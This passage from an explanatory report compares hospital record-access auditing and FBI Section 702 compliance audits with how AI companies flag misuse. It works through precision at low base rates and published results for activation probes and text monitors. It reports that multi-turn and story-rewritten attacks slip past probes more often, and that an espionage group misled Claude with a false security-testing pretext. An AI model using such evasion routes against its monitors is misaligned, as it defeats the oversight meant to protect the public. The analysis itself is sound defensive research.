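Anomaly detection looks for accesses that differ from the rest, so it doesn't need a list of suspicious relationships or legitimate reasons for access. One common method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the log at random points, for example into accesses before and after 3 a.m., and counts how many splits it takes to separate each access from all the others. Unusual accesses take fewer splits, so they get higher scores.

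*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) compared Isolation Forest with fixed rules on 500 simulated sessions at several hospitals and clinics, including 99 artificial anomalies. The rules flagged all 99 anomalies with a precision of about 0.85, which implies about 17 false flags among the 401 normal sessions. Isolation Forest produced fewer alerts but missed some anomalies.

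This result shows that the rules work on the kinds of anomaly in the simulation, such as an employee of one provider opening another provider's record outside normal hours. It can't show how often real snoopers behave that way. Nearly 20% of the simulated sessions were anomalies, which is probably a much higher share than in a real hospital.

Simulated results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the problem. Yeng and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier studies and then tested several classifiers on simulated logs. The best precision was 0.655 in one version of the test, but three classifiers reached 0.998 in another, where they only had to separate malicious from non-malicious behaviour. A hospital couldn't use these figures to predict how precise a product would be.

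Hoang explains that hospitals can seldom share real logs, because of privacy and liability. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* also notes that tests on real audit logs are rare. It adds that earlier research has paid little attention to practical matters such as setting a different baseline for each job. Separate baselines would matter in a hospital because an intravenous-line nurse opens records in many departments every day, and a method that compared this nurse with ward nurses would keep raising false alarms.

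### Training a classifier on real cases

A classifier learns from accesses that people have already judged. Kim and colleagues reported on one in 2011, using data that Menon and colleagues later reused. They used clustering and rules to filter 25.5 million access records and left another 8.6 million unfiltered for comparison. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.998 with filtering and 0.960 without it.

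AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off score. The area under it is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate access. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

Kim and colleagues' AUCs of 0.960 and 0.998 are both high, but the difference between them is larger than it looks. On average, 4% of legitimate accesses rank above a violation at an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.2% at 0.998. If these rates held for a week of 4 million accesses, an average of about 160,000 legitimate accesses would rank above a violation at the lower AUC and about 8,000 at the higher. AUC doesn't depend on how rare violations are, so most flags can be false even when the score is excellent.

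Menon and colleagues extended this work by adding the history of the people involved. Their reasoning was that an employee who has snooped before is more likely to do so again, and that a patient with an unusual condition may attract several snoopers. In simplified form, the score for an access is:

score = f(w·x + a·b + g + d + m)

The first term, w·x, weighs known features of the access, such as whether the patient recently visited a clinic or shares the employee's surname. The vectors a and b are numerical profiles of the employee and the patient, which the software learns from past accesses. Their product measures how suspicious the combination is. The remaining terms adjust for the employee (g), the patient (d) and the overall average (m), and f converts the total into a prediction. Recommendation systems use the same approach to predict whether a viewer will like a film.

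### Who decided which accesses were violations?

All of these figures measure agreement with people's judgements about which accesses were violations. In the data that Kim's and Menon's groups used, security experts at two Boston hospitals made those judgements. They labelled 1,504 of the 34.1 million accesses logged over six months of 2009, or roughly one in 23,000. They judged about one in eight of these to be violations, fewer than 200 in all.

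Menon and colleagues found that the experts tended to label conspicuously improper accesses rather than a random selection, so a classifier may do well on these labels and still miss subtle snooping. In addition, for each employee in the data, either every labelled access was a violation or none was, because the security officers had picked out suspicious employees and then sampled those employees' accesses.

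This is a serious problem for any claim about accuracy, because a model given each employee's identity could score almost perfectly by memorising who was guilty, without learning what snooping looks like. Menon and colleagues therefore removed the identities of employees and patients before training, keeping only the broader clusters to which they belonged. That prevents simple memorisation, but the labels remain doubtful. Even a habitual snooper presumably spends most of the day doing ordinary work, so some of the accesses labelled as violations may have been legitimate.

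The AUC of 0.998 is therefore best read as a measure of how well the classifier reproduced the officers' suspicions. The comparison with 0.960 is also uncertain, because some of the improvement may have come from easier cases if filtering changed which accesses the officers labelled.

A random sample would avoid these biases but would contain almost no snooping. If one access in 10,000 were improper (an invented figure), a random sample of 1,504 would contain 0.15 violations on average. Researchers therefore have to look for violations where they expect to find them, which shapes what their classifiers learn.

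None of the studies above reports how many of a working hospital's alerts investigation confirmed as violations. The one-in-eight figure from Boston comes closest, but it describes a sample chosen partly on suspicion. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a trial at a large medical centre, treats accesses by 444 employees as unauthorised because the monitoring system had flagged them. That may be reasonable for a trial of warnings, but it doesn't help estimate the system's precision.

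### Three hard cases

Most of these methods fail when staff provide emergency cover. Suppose a nurse covers a shift on an unfamiliar ward and at 3 a.m. opens the record of a patient who has just collapsed. The patient has no appointment with the nurse, and the hour and department are unusual for that nurse. An anomaly detector would probably flag the access, and explanation-based auditing would find no reason for it until someone wrote a note. If the auditing software could read the shift roster, it could confirm that the nurse was assigned to that ward.

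Rosters can also help show whether an employee had a legitimate reason to open a relative's record. *HIPAA Highlight December 2025* (2025), a guidance sheet for health workers, generally forbids them to open the record of a relative, friend or co-worker. It makes an exception for an employee who is the only person working, has a business reason and can't ask a colleague to help. A receptionist alone on duty may therefore open her brother's record when he walks in for treatment. The log entry would look the same if she opened it out of curiosity.

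The same guidance tells employees to view their own records only through the patient portal, not with their work login. Software can detect violations of this rule almost perfectly by checking whether the employee and the patient are the same person. But these violations don't harm anyone else's privacy, so a hospital that counted them among its successes would overstate its ability to catch harmful snooping.

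Suppose a nurse becomes a patient on the ward where she works. A co-worker rule flags every colleague who opens her record and a group template clears them all, so neither method separates the colleagues treating her from those who are curious. Combining the methods doesn't help much. A reviewer would need to know who was caring for her that day and which parts of the record they opened.

Access to a celebrity's record is fairly easy to review. Many employees have a proper reason to open the record, but a reviewer can list everyone who did and check each person in turn. The same is true for people who become well known through a crime or a disaster. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that UK health service employers dismissed 11 employees and warned 14 others for opening records related to the Nottingham knife attacks. About 40 employees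 at a Cambridgeshire hospital also opened a seriously injured child's record without proper justification. OIPC's *Information and Privacy Commissioner confirms health authority updates following snooping incidents* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy regulator found 71 incidents by 36 health workers, all related to a driver's attack on the 2025 Lapu Lapu Day festival in Vancouver.

These cases show that review can identify snoopers once a hospital knows whose record to check. They are weaker evidence that review can catch snooping on patients whose records nobody is watching. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had received more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations by mid-November 2026, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). Some involved staff who looked up people they knew. Like AI companies'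 counts of banned accounts, this total doesn't measure the share of misuse that was detected.

### What carries over to AI logs

The hospital's greatest advantage is a second set of records. Somebody usually makes Alice's appointment before Dr. Dave opens her file, for reasons unrelated to auditing. Most of the evidence comes from people other than the doctor being audited, but there are exceptions. Under one of Fabbri and LeFevre's templates, an access counts as explained if the doctor added a document to the patient's file, which a determined snooper could do.

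A hospital can check a doctor's access to a patient's record against its appointment book. An AI company usually has only the conversation, in which any explanation comes from the user under review. The espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 told Claude that it was testing clients' defences, and accepting that explanation meant relying on the group's own word.

An AI company could create the missing records for some business customers. If the fake bank messages in the Larkfield example were for a training exercise, the proof would be in a contract the company has never seen. The company could ask security firms to register each exercise in advance, with the client's name and the dates, and confirm it with the client. Software could then clear requests that matched a registered exercise and leave the others for reviewers. This wouldn't work for most members of the public. Someone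 who asks which medicines are dangerous together may be a worried parent, a novelist or a poisoner, and the company has no record, like a hospital appointment, that would explain the request.

AI companies have the advantage of reading the request, but this helps most when the user is careless or candid. When a request has both innocent and harmful uses, the company may know less than a hospital would.

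Labelling AI query logs poses nearly the same problem. If reviewers mostly label conversations from accounts they already suspect, a classifier may learn to recognise those accounts by their language, working hours or software instead of learning to recognise misuse. Menon and colleagues' experience suggests that a company should test its classifier on accounts absent from the training data, and that its reviewers should label the ordinary conversations of suspicious accounts as carefully as the alarming ones.

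## What a compliance rate measures in audits of FBI searches

Hospitals rarely learn which employee accesses were improper. For one kind of FBI search, however, US government lawyers judge every recorded case, and the government publishes the resulting compliance rate, most recently 98.9%. This rate is weaker evidence than it seems that logs and later review can control people with authorised access, because the FBI also changed its software and approval rules in the same years, and the rate excludes any search that the software didn't record.

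Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) reviews general procedures that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit every year, rather than approving each target. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations. In 2024, those targets made up about 3.67% of all targets.

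The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but the FBI doesn't need a warrant for a U.S. person query, such as a search for an American's name, email address or phone number. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year after April 2024.

### Three conditions for a search

Every search of the data, whether for an American or a foreigner, must meet the "query standard". The search must have an authorised purpose (retrieving foreign intelligence), have a specific factual basis for expecting to find some, and be reasonably tailored.

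Suppose an agent investigating foreign hackers learns that they have been emailing an engineer at an American power company. A search for the engineer's email address could meet all three conditions, but a search for everyone in the company's staff directory would not, because the agent has no facts about the other employees.

A search can also fail the standard for trivial reasons. One employee failed the purpose condition by searching for spam to mark it as unimportant. A search for a misspelt name fails the factual condition, because the employee has no facts about whoever the misspelling might identify.

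### What the auditors found

Lawyers in the DOJ's National Security Division (NSD) review the FBI's searches and report violations to the FISA Court and Congress. They found no significant problems for several years after 2008. Violations increased from about 2016, and NSD blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. For example, some employees ran searches on people they were vetting to see whether anything derogatory came up, without separate facts about each person to justify the search.

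The software allowed batch searches, in which an employee ran many search terms at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2020 and 2021 NSD reported batch searches on over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and on people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020. Staff also searched improperly for members of Congress and for people suspected of involvement in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

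Other violations were accidents. The FBI's software searched Section 702 data by default, along with other databases, and some employees didn't realise they were searching it. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff would be less likely to miss a threat.

Staff also had to label each query to show whether its search term identified an American. NSD found more than 60,000 labelling errors in 2021, and in over 90% of them an employee had not labelled a U.S. person query as one. These missed labels matter most for auditing, because the extra protections for Americans apply only if the label is right.

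The FISA Court noticed one violation because a reported number was suspiciously low. The DOJ reported that over three months the FBI had made no U.S. person queries solely to find evidence of a crime. The court replied in 2021 that this "strains credulity".

### From a drop-down menu to prior approval

Between 2019 and 2024 the FBI, the DOJ and Congress changed the search process repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Problem |
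|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff must give a reason for each U.S. person query, which they can pick from a drop-down menu | Auditors couldn't tell why staff had searched |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more queries | One mistake could cause thousands of violations |
| June–August 2021 | The software leaves out Section 702 data unless the employee opts in | Staff searched the data by accident |
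| Autumn 2021 | Staff must write the reason in their own words | Menu options revealed little about the particular search |
| March 2022 | Senior officials or lawyers must approve searches on politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects | Staff had searched for members of Congress and government employees |
| September 2023 | Staff must write the reason before the search runs, and a lawyer must approve every batch | Some staff had read results without giving a reason |
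| April 2024 | A supervisor or lawyer must approve each U.S. person query, and the DOJ must audit each one within 180 days | Congress wanted stricter control of searches on Americans |

The FBI twice changed how employees recorded the written justification. In the 2019 version, the software hid the results until the employee chose a reason from a menu, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation. The FISA Court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, so the FBI replaced the menu with a text box. Employees still filled in the box after running the search, and NSD found several cases of employees bypassing it. The FBI therefore required them to fill in the box before running the search.

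An AI company that asked business customers to justify sensitive requests could easily repeat the first mistake. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a menu option labelled "security testing", because an honest tester and a criminal would both select it.

### Four rates that don't measure the same thing

The Inspector General reports the first three rates in the table below. The fourth comes from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet by ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

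| Rate | Auditor | When staff made the searches | Searches reviewed | Rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | FBI's Office of Internal Auditing | April 2020–March 2021 | A sample of 2,159 | Query standard |
| 96% | FBI's Office of Internal Auditing | July 2021–March 2022 | A sample of 558 | Query standard |
| 98.6% | NSD | 20 April 2024–20 April 2025 | About 9,089, every search that staff had labelled as a U.S. person query | Query standard, approvals, written justifications and other procedures |
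| 98.9% | NSD | Not given | Number not given; U.S. person queries that the FBI had identified | Not given |

These four rates are not directly comparable. The two samples included searches of data from older FISA powers, which require a court order for each target. They also included searches for foreigners, with U.S. person queries making up 64% of the first sample and 80% of the second. NSD's 98.6% covers only U.S. person queries of Section 702 data, but it measures compliance with more rules. It would be 99.3% under the query standard alone.

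Part of the increase in the compliance rate from 82% to 96% could also come from auditors judging similar searches differently. NSD staff thought that the FBI's audit office understood the query standard better by its second audit. Nobody has measured how much this affected the rate.

NSD's own results allow a better comparison, because the auditor and the standard stayed roughly the same. The share of reviewed queries that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year from April 2024. This series is also imperfect, since NSD could examine only a fraction of searches in the earlier years, but a real improvement in the recorded searches seems the most likely explanation for such a large fall.

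The rate also treats every violation as equal. NSD found 127 violations among the 9,089 queries, and 68 of these failed the query standard:

- 37 contained typing errors.
- 13 were too broad, nearly all because staff had left out a limit that a lawyer had approved, such as a restriction to one type of case.
- 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis.

Most of the other 59 lacked a required approval. In about 0.2% of the queries, the FBI misjudged whether it had grounds to search for someone. If all 127 violations had been baseless searches for journalists, the compliance rate would still have been 98.6%.

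NSD has no direct access to the FBI's databases. It works from logs that the FBI sends every week, and asks the FBI's audit office or the employee when it needs more information. An employee who invented a plausible justification for a search might pass the review, which is a problem with insiders more generally. The Inspector General relied on NSD's judgements and didn't check individual searches independently.

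### How much of the improvement came from auditing?

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General assessed which reforms had probably helped, but it didn't try to measure the effect of each one because the FBI had adopted so many within a few years. The order of events provides further evidence about which reforms helped.

Changing the default setting stopped most accidental searches. The FISA Court compared the three months after the change with a three-month period earlier in 2021 and found a "precipitous decline" in U.S. person queries. The court could see no explanation other than the new setting.

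Prior approval seems to have worked well for batches. NSD found tens of thousands of violations in batch searches from 2019 through 2021. Since September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch, NSD has found only two batch queries that failed the query standard. But staff also ran far fewer batches, down from 51 in the spring of 2022 to 5 in the spring of 2025, and FBI witnesses attributed at least some of this drop to the approval rule.

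Approval also seems to have helped with sensitive searches. Staff labelled 1,075 of the 9,089 queries as sensitive, and among these NSD found none that failed the query standard. Paul Abbate, the FBI's Deputy Director for most of that year, recalled refusing several requests. But the FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody can count the improper searches that the approval rule prevented. When the Inspector General recommended keeping a record, the FBI replied that doing so would use resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. The Inspector General disagreed and said a simple spreadsheet would be enough.

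Less of the improvement can be credited directly to auditing. NSD was already reviewing samples of searches during the years when it found the most violations. The share of reviewed queries that failed the standard had already fallen by about two-thirds when the full audit of U.S. person queries began in April 2024. The approval rule for all U.S. person queries took effect the same day, so the effects of the rule and the full audit on the last part of the improvement can't be separated.

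But the FBI might never have made the other reforms without the audits. NSD's reviews found the problems with batches, default settings and labels, and the FISA Court used those findings to press for changes. The written justification made employees think about the standard before searching and gave auditors something specific to judge. Staff don't have to write one for searches on foreigners, and may have forgotten their reasons when an auditor asks weeks or months later.

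This use of a log differs from using it to catch individuals. If an AI company's reviewers found that one feature attracted a large share of fraudulent requests, the company could redesign that feature, which might prevent more fraud than banning accounts one at a time.

### Searches that nobody recorded

The FBI's main database for Section 702 searches included an "advanced filter function". An employee could use a menu to choose a case file, or a target's phone number or email address. The software then listed the people who had been in contact with that target, and the employee could select one and read that person's communications.

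If the person was American, the employee had searched for an American's communications. But the software didn't count the selection as a query, so it required no approval or justification and made no record for NSD to audit.

NSD learned of the filter in about August 2024. Its lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff use the database during office visits and training, and have periodically discovered faulty functions. Searches made with the filter left no log entries, so a closer reading of the logs wouldn't have revealed them. NSD notified the FISA Court and, after several months, concluded that using the filter counted as a query. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025. Later that year it introduced a version that records each use and prompts users with the usual questions.

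NSD thought most of the filter searches would have met the query standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed the original results. That is reasonable, but NSD couldn't check it without records. NSD also concluded that any U.S. person queries among the filter searches had probably broken the rules on approval, justification and record-keeping.

The effect on the compliance rate depends on coverage, the share of searches that appear in the log:

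true rate = (c × r) + ((1 − c) × u)

Here c is coverage, r is the compliance rate among recorded searches, and u is the rate among unrecorded ones. Suppose coverage was 90% and the recorded rate was 98.6%. The true rate would be 88.7% if every unrecorded search broke the rules and 98.7% if none did. Auditing the recorded searches more carefully can't narrow this range, and the range can't be calculated if coverage is unknown.

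No published source gives the number of filter searches, so the table below combines NSD's results for the 9,089 recorded queries with invented numbers of unrecorded queries. The middle columns are based on the query standard alone, and the last column is based on all the rules.

| Unrecorded U.S. person queries | Query standard, if 5% of them failed | Query standard, if 20% of them failed | All rules, if every one of them broke a rule |
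|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| 9,000 | 97.1% | 89.7% | 49.5% |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 83.0% | 15.2% |

If NSD was right that these searches generally lacked approvals and records, the last column is the closest match for the official 98.6%, which also counts such lapses as violations. In that column, the rate would roughly halve if there were about as many unrecorded searches as recorded ones. The effect is much smaller in the middle columns because most of the filter searches there are assumed to have had a proper basis.

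Mislabelled searches are a more manageable gap in the audit because they are still in the log, so a sample can be used to estimate how many there are. NSD checked about 11,200 queries that staff had labelled as searches for foreigners and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were really U.S. person queries. One employee following outdated guidance made 37 of the 66. If the FBI ran 100,000 queries with that label in a year (an invented figure), about 600 U.S. person queries would fall outside the full audit at the same rate.

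An AI company could create a similar gap in its log by adding a feature, such as a tool that summarises files in the background, that sends requests to its model through a route the log doesn't cover. Comparing the number of requests the model processed with the number of log entries might reveal the gap, but it wouldn't recover what people had asked.

Other agencies may also have used filters like the FBI's. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that on 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved another year of Section 702 procedures but objected to tools that analysts used to process messages. The court reportedly required agencies to redesign the tools to follow the rules for searches on Americans. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal institute that favours stricter limits, cites press reports that the FBI, the National Security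 Agency and the CIA all used such tools.

The opinion remains classified, and the details are uncertain. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that the tools let FBI staff select people from lists already drawn from the larger collection. She acknowledged that it was unclear how analysts identified particular Americans in those lists.

### The government's case and the critics' case

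The government argues that the 2024 reforms are working. ODNI's *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026) says they are fully implemented and that the FBI's own audit office, in addition to NSD, reviews every U.S. person query. It also cites a 94% fall in these queries between 2022 and 2025. The Inspector General agreed that the widespread violations of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but thought one year of results was too little to show that the problem was over.

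Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* counters that, because of the filter, nobody knows the number of searches or the compliance rate for 2024 or 2025. The Brennan Center adds that if reports of the March 2026 opinion are accurate, the 2025 counts for other agencies are also incomplete.

The critics are right about the denominator. The 98.9% in ODNI's fact sheet is accurately described as applying to "FBI-identified" queries, so it excludes any search the FBI failed to identify as a query. But missing records aren't evidence of abuse, and NSD's reason for thinking that most filter searches had a proper basis is plausible. The available evidence doesn't fully support either side. It shows that recorded searches improved a great deal, but the quality of the unrecorded ones is unknown.

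Many critics want Congress to require a warrant or similar court order before FBI staff read an American's messages. The government used to argue that this would overwhelm the courts. Just Security responds that this argument is much weaker now if the FBI really searches for Americans' messages only a few thousand times a year. Most proposals would also let the FBI check, before applying, whether the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's own statistics, this check would make 62–98% of the applications unnecessary.

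A warrant rule would give the decision to a judge, but it wouldn't solve the recording problem by itself. Software that fails to recognise a search as a query wouldn't prompt staff to get a warrant either. Goitein's proposal to redefine "query" addresses this more directly. She told The American Prospect that the definition should cover any search made to find Americans' information, however staff retrieve it.

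### Fewer searches, perhaps including proper ones

The number of recorded U.S. person queries fell faster than the violation rate. The figures up to 2024 come from the Inspector General, and the 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter reported by The Record.

| Year ending in November | U.S. person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
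| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the increase in 2021 came from batches of searches for a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. These figures count repeated searches for the same term only once. Just Security gives a total of around 200,000 for 2022 under an earlier counting method, compared with 119,383 in the table. NSD's audit total of 9,089 includes repeats and covers different months, so it can't be compared directly with the 5,518.

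Much of the fall was desirable, because it removed accidental searches and baseless batch searches. But several FBI and NSD officials told the Inspector General they were very concerned that staff were no longer making searches they should make, which could cause the FBI to miss a threat. The causes they suggested were long approval forms, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of penalties, which some employees called "FISA jail". Many searches also return nothing, so an employee may decide they aren't worth the effort.

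The evidence for this concern is weak. Neither the FBI, NSD nor the Inspector General has analysed what caused the decline, and none of the interviewed employees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard that others were. At least one medium-sized FBI office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those on foreigners. Staff interviewed there didn't find the process too burdensome, and agents and analysts liked having a record that protected them.

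A compliance rate can rise because staff avoid proper searches. Suppose an office makes 1,000 searches, of which 900 are clearly proper and 100 are borderline, and an auditor rejects 40 of the borderline ones. The compliance rate is 96%. If staff stop making borderline searches, the rate rises to 100%, but the office loses 60 searches that the auditor would have accepted. The rate doesn't measure this loss, so to detect it, someone would have to review investigations for searches that staff could properly have made but didn't.

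AI companies face a similar problem with their users. If a company's warnings discourage security researchers as well as criminals, the share of its traffic that is misuse could fall while legitimate users lose a useful service.

The increase from 5,518 to 7,413 is also hard to interpret. Staff may have become more confident, or the redesigned filter may have begun recording searches that the old one missed. The FBI gave no reason in its letter, according to The Record.

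The FBI did run many more searches for evidence that might help clear a defendant, which prosecutors must give to the defense under the Supreme Court case *Brady*. The American Prospect, drawing on ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), reported that these searches rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. If they are counted the same way in the yearly totals, they account for about half of the 2025 increase. Goitein suspects that staff are misusing the category, which is one of the few exceptions to the ban on searching only for evidence of a crime. The FBI may instead have become more careful about defendants' rights. Reviewers can't tell which explanation is right from the counts alone, but they probably could from the written justifications.

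### The audit's uncertain future

The FBI's internal audit office has never been fully staffed. During the Inspector General's review, its national security audit unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. The office had put forward candidates, but a government hiring freeze in January 2025 interrupted the process. The contract for half of the unit's staff was due to end in 2026. The FBI also moved the office into its Inspection Division and eliminated the senior post that had led it.

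NSD told the Inspector General that this office lacked the expertise to take sole responsibility for reporting violations to the court and Congress. The Inspector General therefore recommended that NSD continue to review every U.S. person query, and that the FBI's auditors either concentrate on areas NSD didn't cover or check samples.

The legal duty to audit every U.S. person query was due to end on 20 April 2026 at the latest. It is unclear whether Congress renewed it. The FBI wrote in September 2025 that it would continue working with NSD to review all these queries, so the full audit may now be the DOJ's choice rather than a legal requirement.

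Section 702 was due to expire at the same time. Congress first extended it by ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026) and then into June. Further attempts to extend it failed (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

The lapse didn't necessarily stop the surveillance. The American Prospect had reported in May that the FISA Court's March ruling would let the programme continue until March 2027 even if Congress did nothing. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cautioned that the court's yearly approval doesn't extend the underlying law. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* described a debate over what a lapse would mean.

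The March 2026 opinion could resolve some of the questions about unrecorded searches. The government released the previous year's opinion on 12 September 2025, 178 days after the court issued it (ODNI, 2025). It missed the 180-day deadline for the 2026 opinion, which fell on 13 September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff then asked the administration to explain the delay by 6 November (VPNLab, 2026, *Senators*). The opinion was still secret in late October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Until the opinion is released, outsiders can't tell whether the newer tools kept records that would let NSD audit the searches retrospectively.

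## False positives when misuse is rare

An AI company's reviewers mostly read what software has flagged, unlike the lawyers who audit FBI searches. How many of those flags are worth reading depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be misuse, depends on three other rates:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all conversations that are misuse and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate but are also flagged.

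Suppose a company's users have a million conversations and 1 in 10,000 is misuse. That makes 100 cases of misuse and 999,900 legitimate conversations. A classifier that detects 93% of misuse and flags 5% of legitimate conversations raises 93 true flags and 49,995 false ones. Precision is 93 out of 50,088, or about 0.2%, so reviewers would read roughly 540 flags for each real case they find.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the false flags fall to about 1,000 and precision rises to 8.5%, or about 1 correct flag in 12. Raising the detection rate from 93% to 100% could not achieve this, because it would add only seven true flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about b × d, the misuse rate times the detection rate, or one in 10,750 legitimate conversations.

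Precision also varies enormously with the base rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 93% and the false positive rate at 0.1%.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

The same classifier could therefore work well against common misuse such as spam but overwhelm reviewers with false flags when used to find people planning a biological attack, who are presumably far rarer.

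### Adding a second stage

A company can have a slower AI model or a person review every flagged conversation. Suppose this second stage keeps the flag on 80% of the real misuse it receives and 2% of the legitimate conversations.

| Process | True flags | False flags | Precision | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positive rate, one stage | 93 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 7 |
| 5% false positive rate, then second stage | 74 | 1,000 | 7% | 26 |
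| 0.1% false positive rate, one stage | 93 | 1,000 | 8.5% | 7 |
| 0.1% false positive rate, then second stage | 74 | 20 | 79% | 26 |

The second stage greatly improves precision, but it also discards 19 cases of misuse that the classifier had caught. A stage that only reviews flagged cases cannot raise the detection rate.

The table probably overstates how well the second stage works, because it treats the legitimate conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged as no harder to judge than any others. Those conversations are likely to come from penetration testers, crime novelists and others whose requests look like misuse. If the second stage kept 20% of the 1,000 false flags instead of 2%, precision in the last row would be 27%, not 79%. The second stage should help most when it uses evidence that the classifier didn't have, such as the account's history.

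### Error rates in published tests

Several groups have measured real detectors, mostly for cyber misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested an activation monitor built by the AI company Reflection AI. An activation monitor, also called a probe, is a small classifier that reads the numbers an AI model computes internally for each token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the monitor needs little extra computation. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra processor for the monitor, the model's output slowed by only 0.6%. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation. It needs more computation, but a company can run it on a stored log months later.

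The test used 6,282 conversations with AI agents from real deployments, simulated attacks and outside vendors. An AI judge divided each conversation into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and labelled them harmful or harmless. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate set. At these thresholds, the activation monitor detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model used as a text monitor.

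That difference matters to a company that wants to interrupt a harmful answer at the right moment. After-the-fact review mainly has to find the right conversations, and the two were almost equal at that, with 94.1% and 92.6%. Under a stricter limit, which allowed only 1% of harmless conversations to be flagged, the activation monitor was again clearly ahead, with 80.2% against 64.9%.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google tested probes designed to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe they selected for further tests missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It did worse on disguised attacks, missing 26% of those that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

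To choose the threshold, the researchers counted a rise in the false positive rate on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than an equal rise in the rate of missed attacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is misuse, this weighting allows about 1,000 more false flags for each additional case caught. That would be reasonable if a flag only triggered a quick second check, but indefensible if every flag led to a ban.

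Kramár and colleagues tested a check like this, in which a probe classified prompts with very low or very high scores and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe alone flags the highest-scoring prompts, so a company would still want a person to review them before banning anyone.

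*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested six general-purpose language models and five specialised filters on single prompts, in a comparison called BELLS. GPT-4, asked only whether each prompt was harmful, did best overall, detecting about 87% of harmful prompts and flagging 1.5% of benign ones. Among the filters, NVIDIA's NeMo flagged 19% of benign prompts, while LLM Guard flagged none but missed nearly all harmful requests that weren't disguised. GPT-4 had done the first round of labelling, which may have favoured it even though it was tested on a separate set. All these models are now several generations old.

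The last column of the table below applies the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 to the measured rates. The systems were tested on different material, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| System | Test material | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation monitor, 5% setting | Agent conversations | 94.1% | 5.44% | 1 in 580 |
| Activation monitor, 1% setting | Agent conversations | 80.2% | 0.98% | 1 in 120 |
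| Kimi K3, 5% setting | Agent conversations | 92.6% | 5.85% | 1 in 630 |
| Kimi K3, 1% setting | Agent conversations | 64.9% | 1.22% | 1 in 190 |
| Google's selected probe | Short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 1 in 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | Short prompts | 91.4% | 0.3% | 1 in 35 |
| GPT-4 in BELLS | Single prompts | 87% | 1.5% | 1 in 170 |

At that base rate, a flag from any one of these detectors could not justify a ban alone, but it could still help decide what to examine next. Under the strict setting, the activation monitor would flag about 9,900 of a million conversations, including 80 of the 100 cases of misuse.

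### Why rates change in real use

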